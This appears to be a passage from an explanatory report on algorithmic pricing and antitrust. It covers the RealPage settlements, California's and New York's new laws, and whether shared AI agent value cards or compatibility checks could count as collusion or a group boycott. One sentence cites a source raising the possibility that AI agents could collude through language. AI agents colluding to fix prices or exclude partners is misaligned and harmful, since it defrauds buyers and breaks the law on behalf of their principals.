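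The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to generate rent recommendations, with a narrow exception for properties that lack their own data. RealPage may train its models on competitors' data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It also can't discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limit on daily price changes must allow decreases as large as the increases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

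Renters sued separately, and a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling companies denied wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Because these cases were settled, they didn't establish whether the software was illegal. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft even tells landlords that they can mostly continue as before.

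Some states have gone further. Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices or commercial terms such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data to set prices or terms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data (Morgan Lewis, 2025), but they made it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, whereas federal law also requires facts that tend to exclude independent action, according to Paul Weiss. Corporate criminal penalties rose to $6 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

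California's law covers every industry, while New York's concerns residential rents, according to Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*. By September 2026, rules differed from state to state and were growing more complex, PYMNTS reported in *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026).

### Could published values count as coordination?

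These cases and laws concern prices and data rather than declared values, so the answer here is an inference. Declaring "privacy first" on a card gives buyers useful information without mentioning price, so it would probably be weak evidence of an agreement. Declaring "no discounts" is riskier because it reveals a seller's pricing plans to rivals. A court might see it as an invitation to collude, especially if several competitors adopted the same words and then stopped discounting.

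The RealPage settlement mainly restricts nonpublic data, so a rule modelled on it would probably not cover coordination through public cards. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* raises the possibility that language, as well as shared data, could lead AI agents to collude.

A shared compatibility check could conceivably fall under California's law if it used competitors' cards to recommend commercial terms, such as whether to publish prices. Even then, a violation would require a conspiracy or coercion. A check that reported only whether two agents were compatible would be harder to describe as a pricing algorithm.

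### Could a compatibility standard count as a boycott?

A principal acting alone is generally free to refuse incompatible partners. A *group boycott* is an agreement, usually among competitors, to refuse to deal with somebody, and it can be unlawful even if its members mean well. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing makers that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs, even though the guild considered copying wrong. In 1961, in *Radiant Burners*, the court let a manufacturer sue a gas association that had denied its burner a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner.

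Not every exclusion is automatically illegal. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that when a cooperative of office suppliers expelled a member, courts had to examine its reasons and the effects before ruling the expulsion illegal, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete.

By analogy, publishing a compatibility standard for principals to use as they like should carry little risk. The risk would grow if competing sellers wrote the standard, agreed to refuse everyone who failed it, and together controlled access to most buyers. Similarly, the proposed Willow Bridge settlement would let the company use outside pricing software that meets certain conditions, but would bar it from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular product. Sellers' agents that each independently choose the same compatibility check would likewise face less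 risk than sellers who agree to adopt it.

The purpose of a refusal matters too. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents seeking equal treatment. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. If a trading club expelled discounters for betraying its values, the expulsion would look much more like the lawyers' refusal than the boycott.
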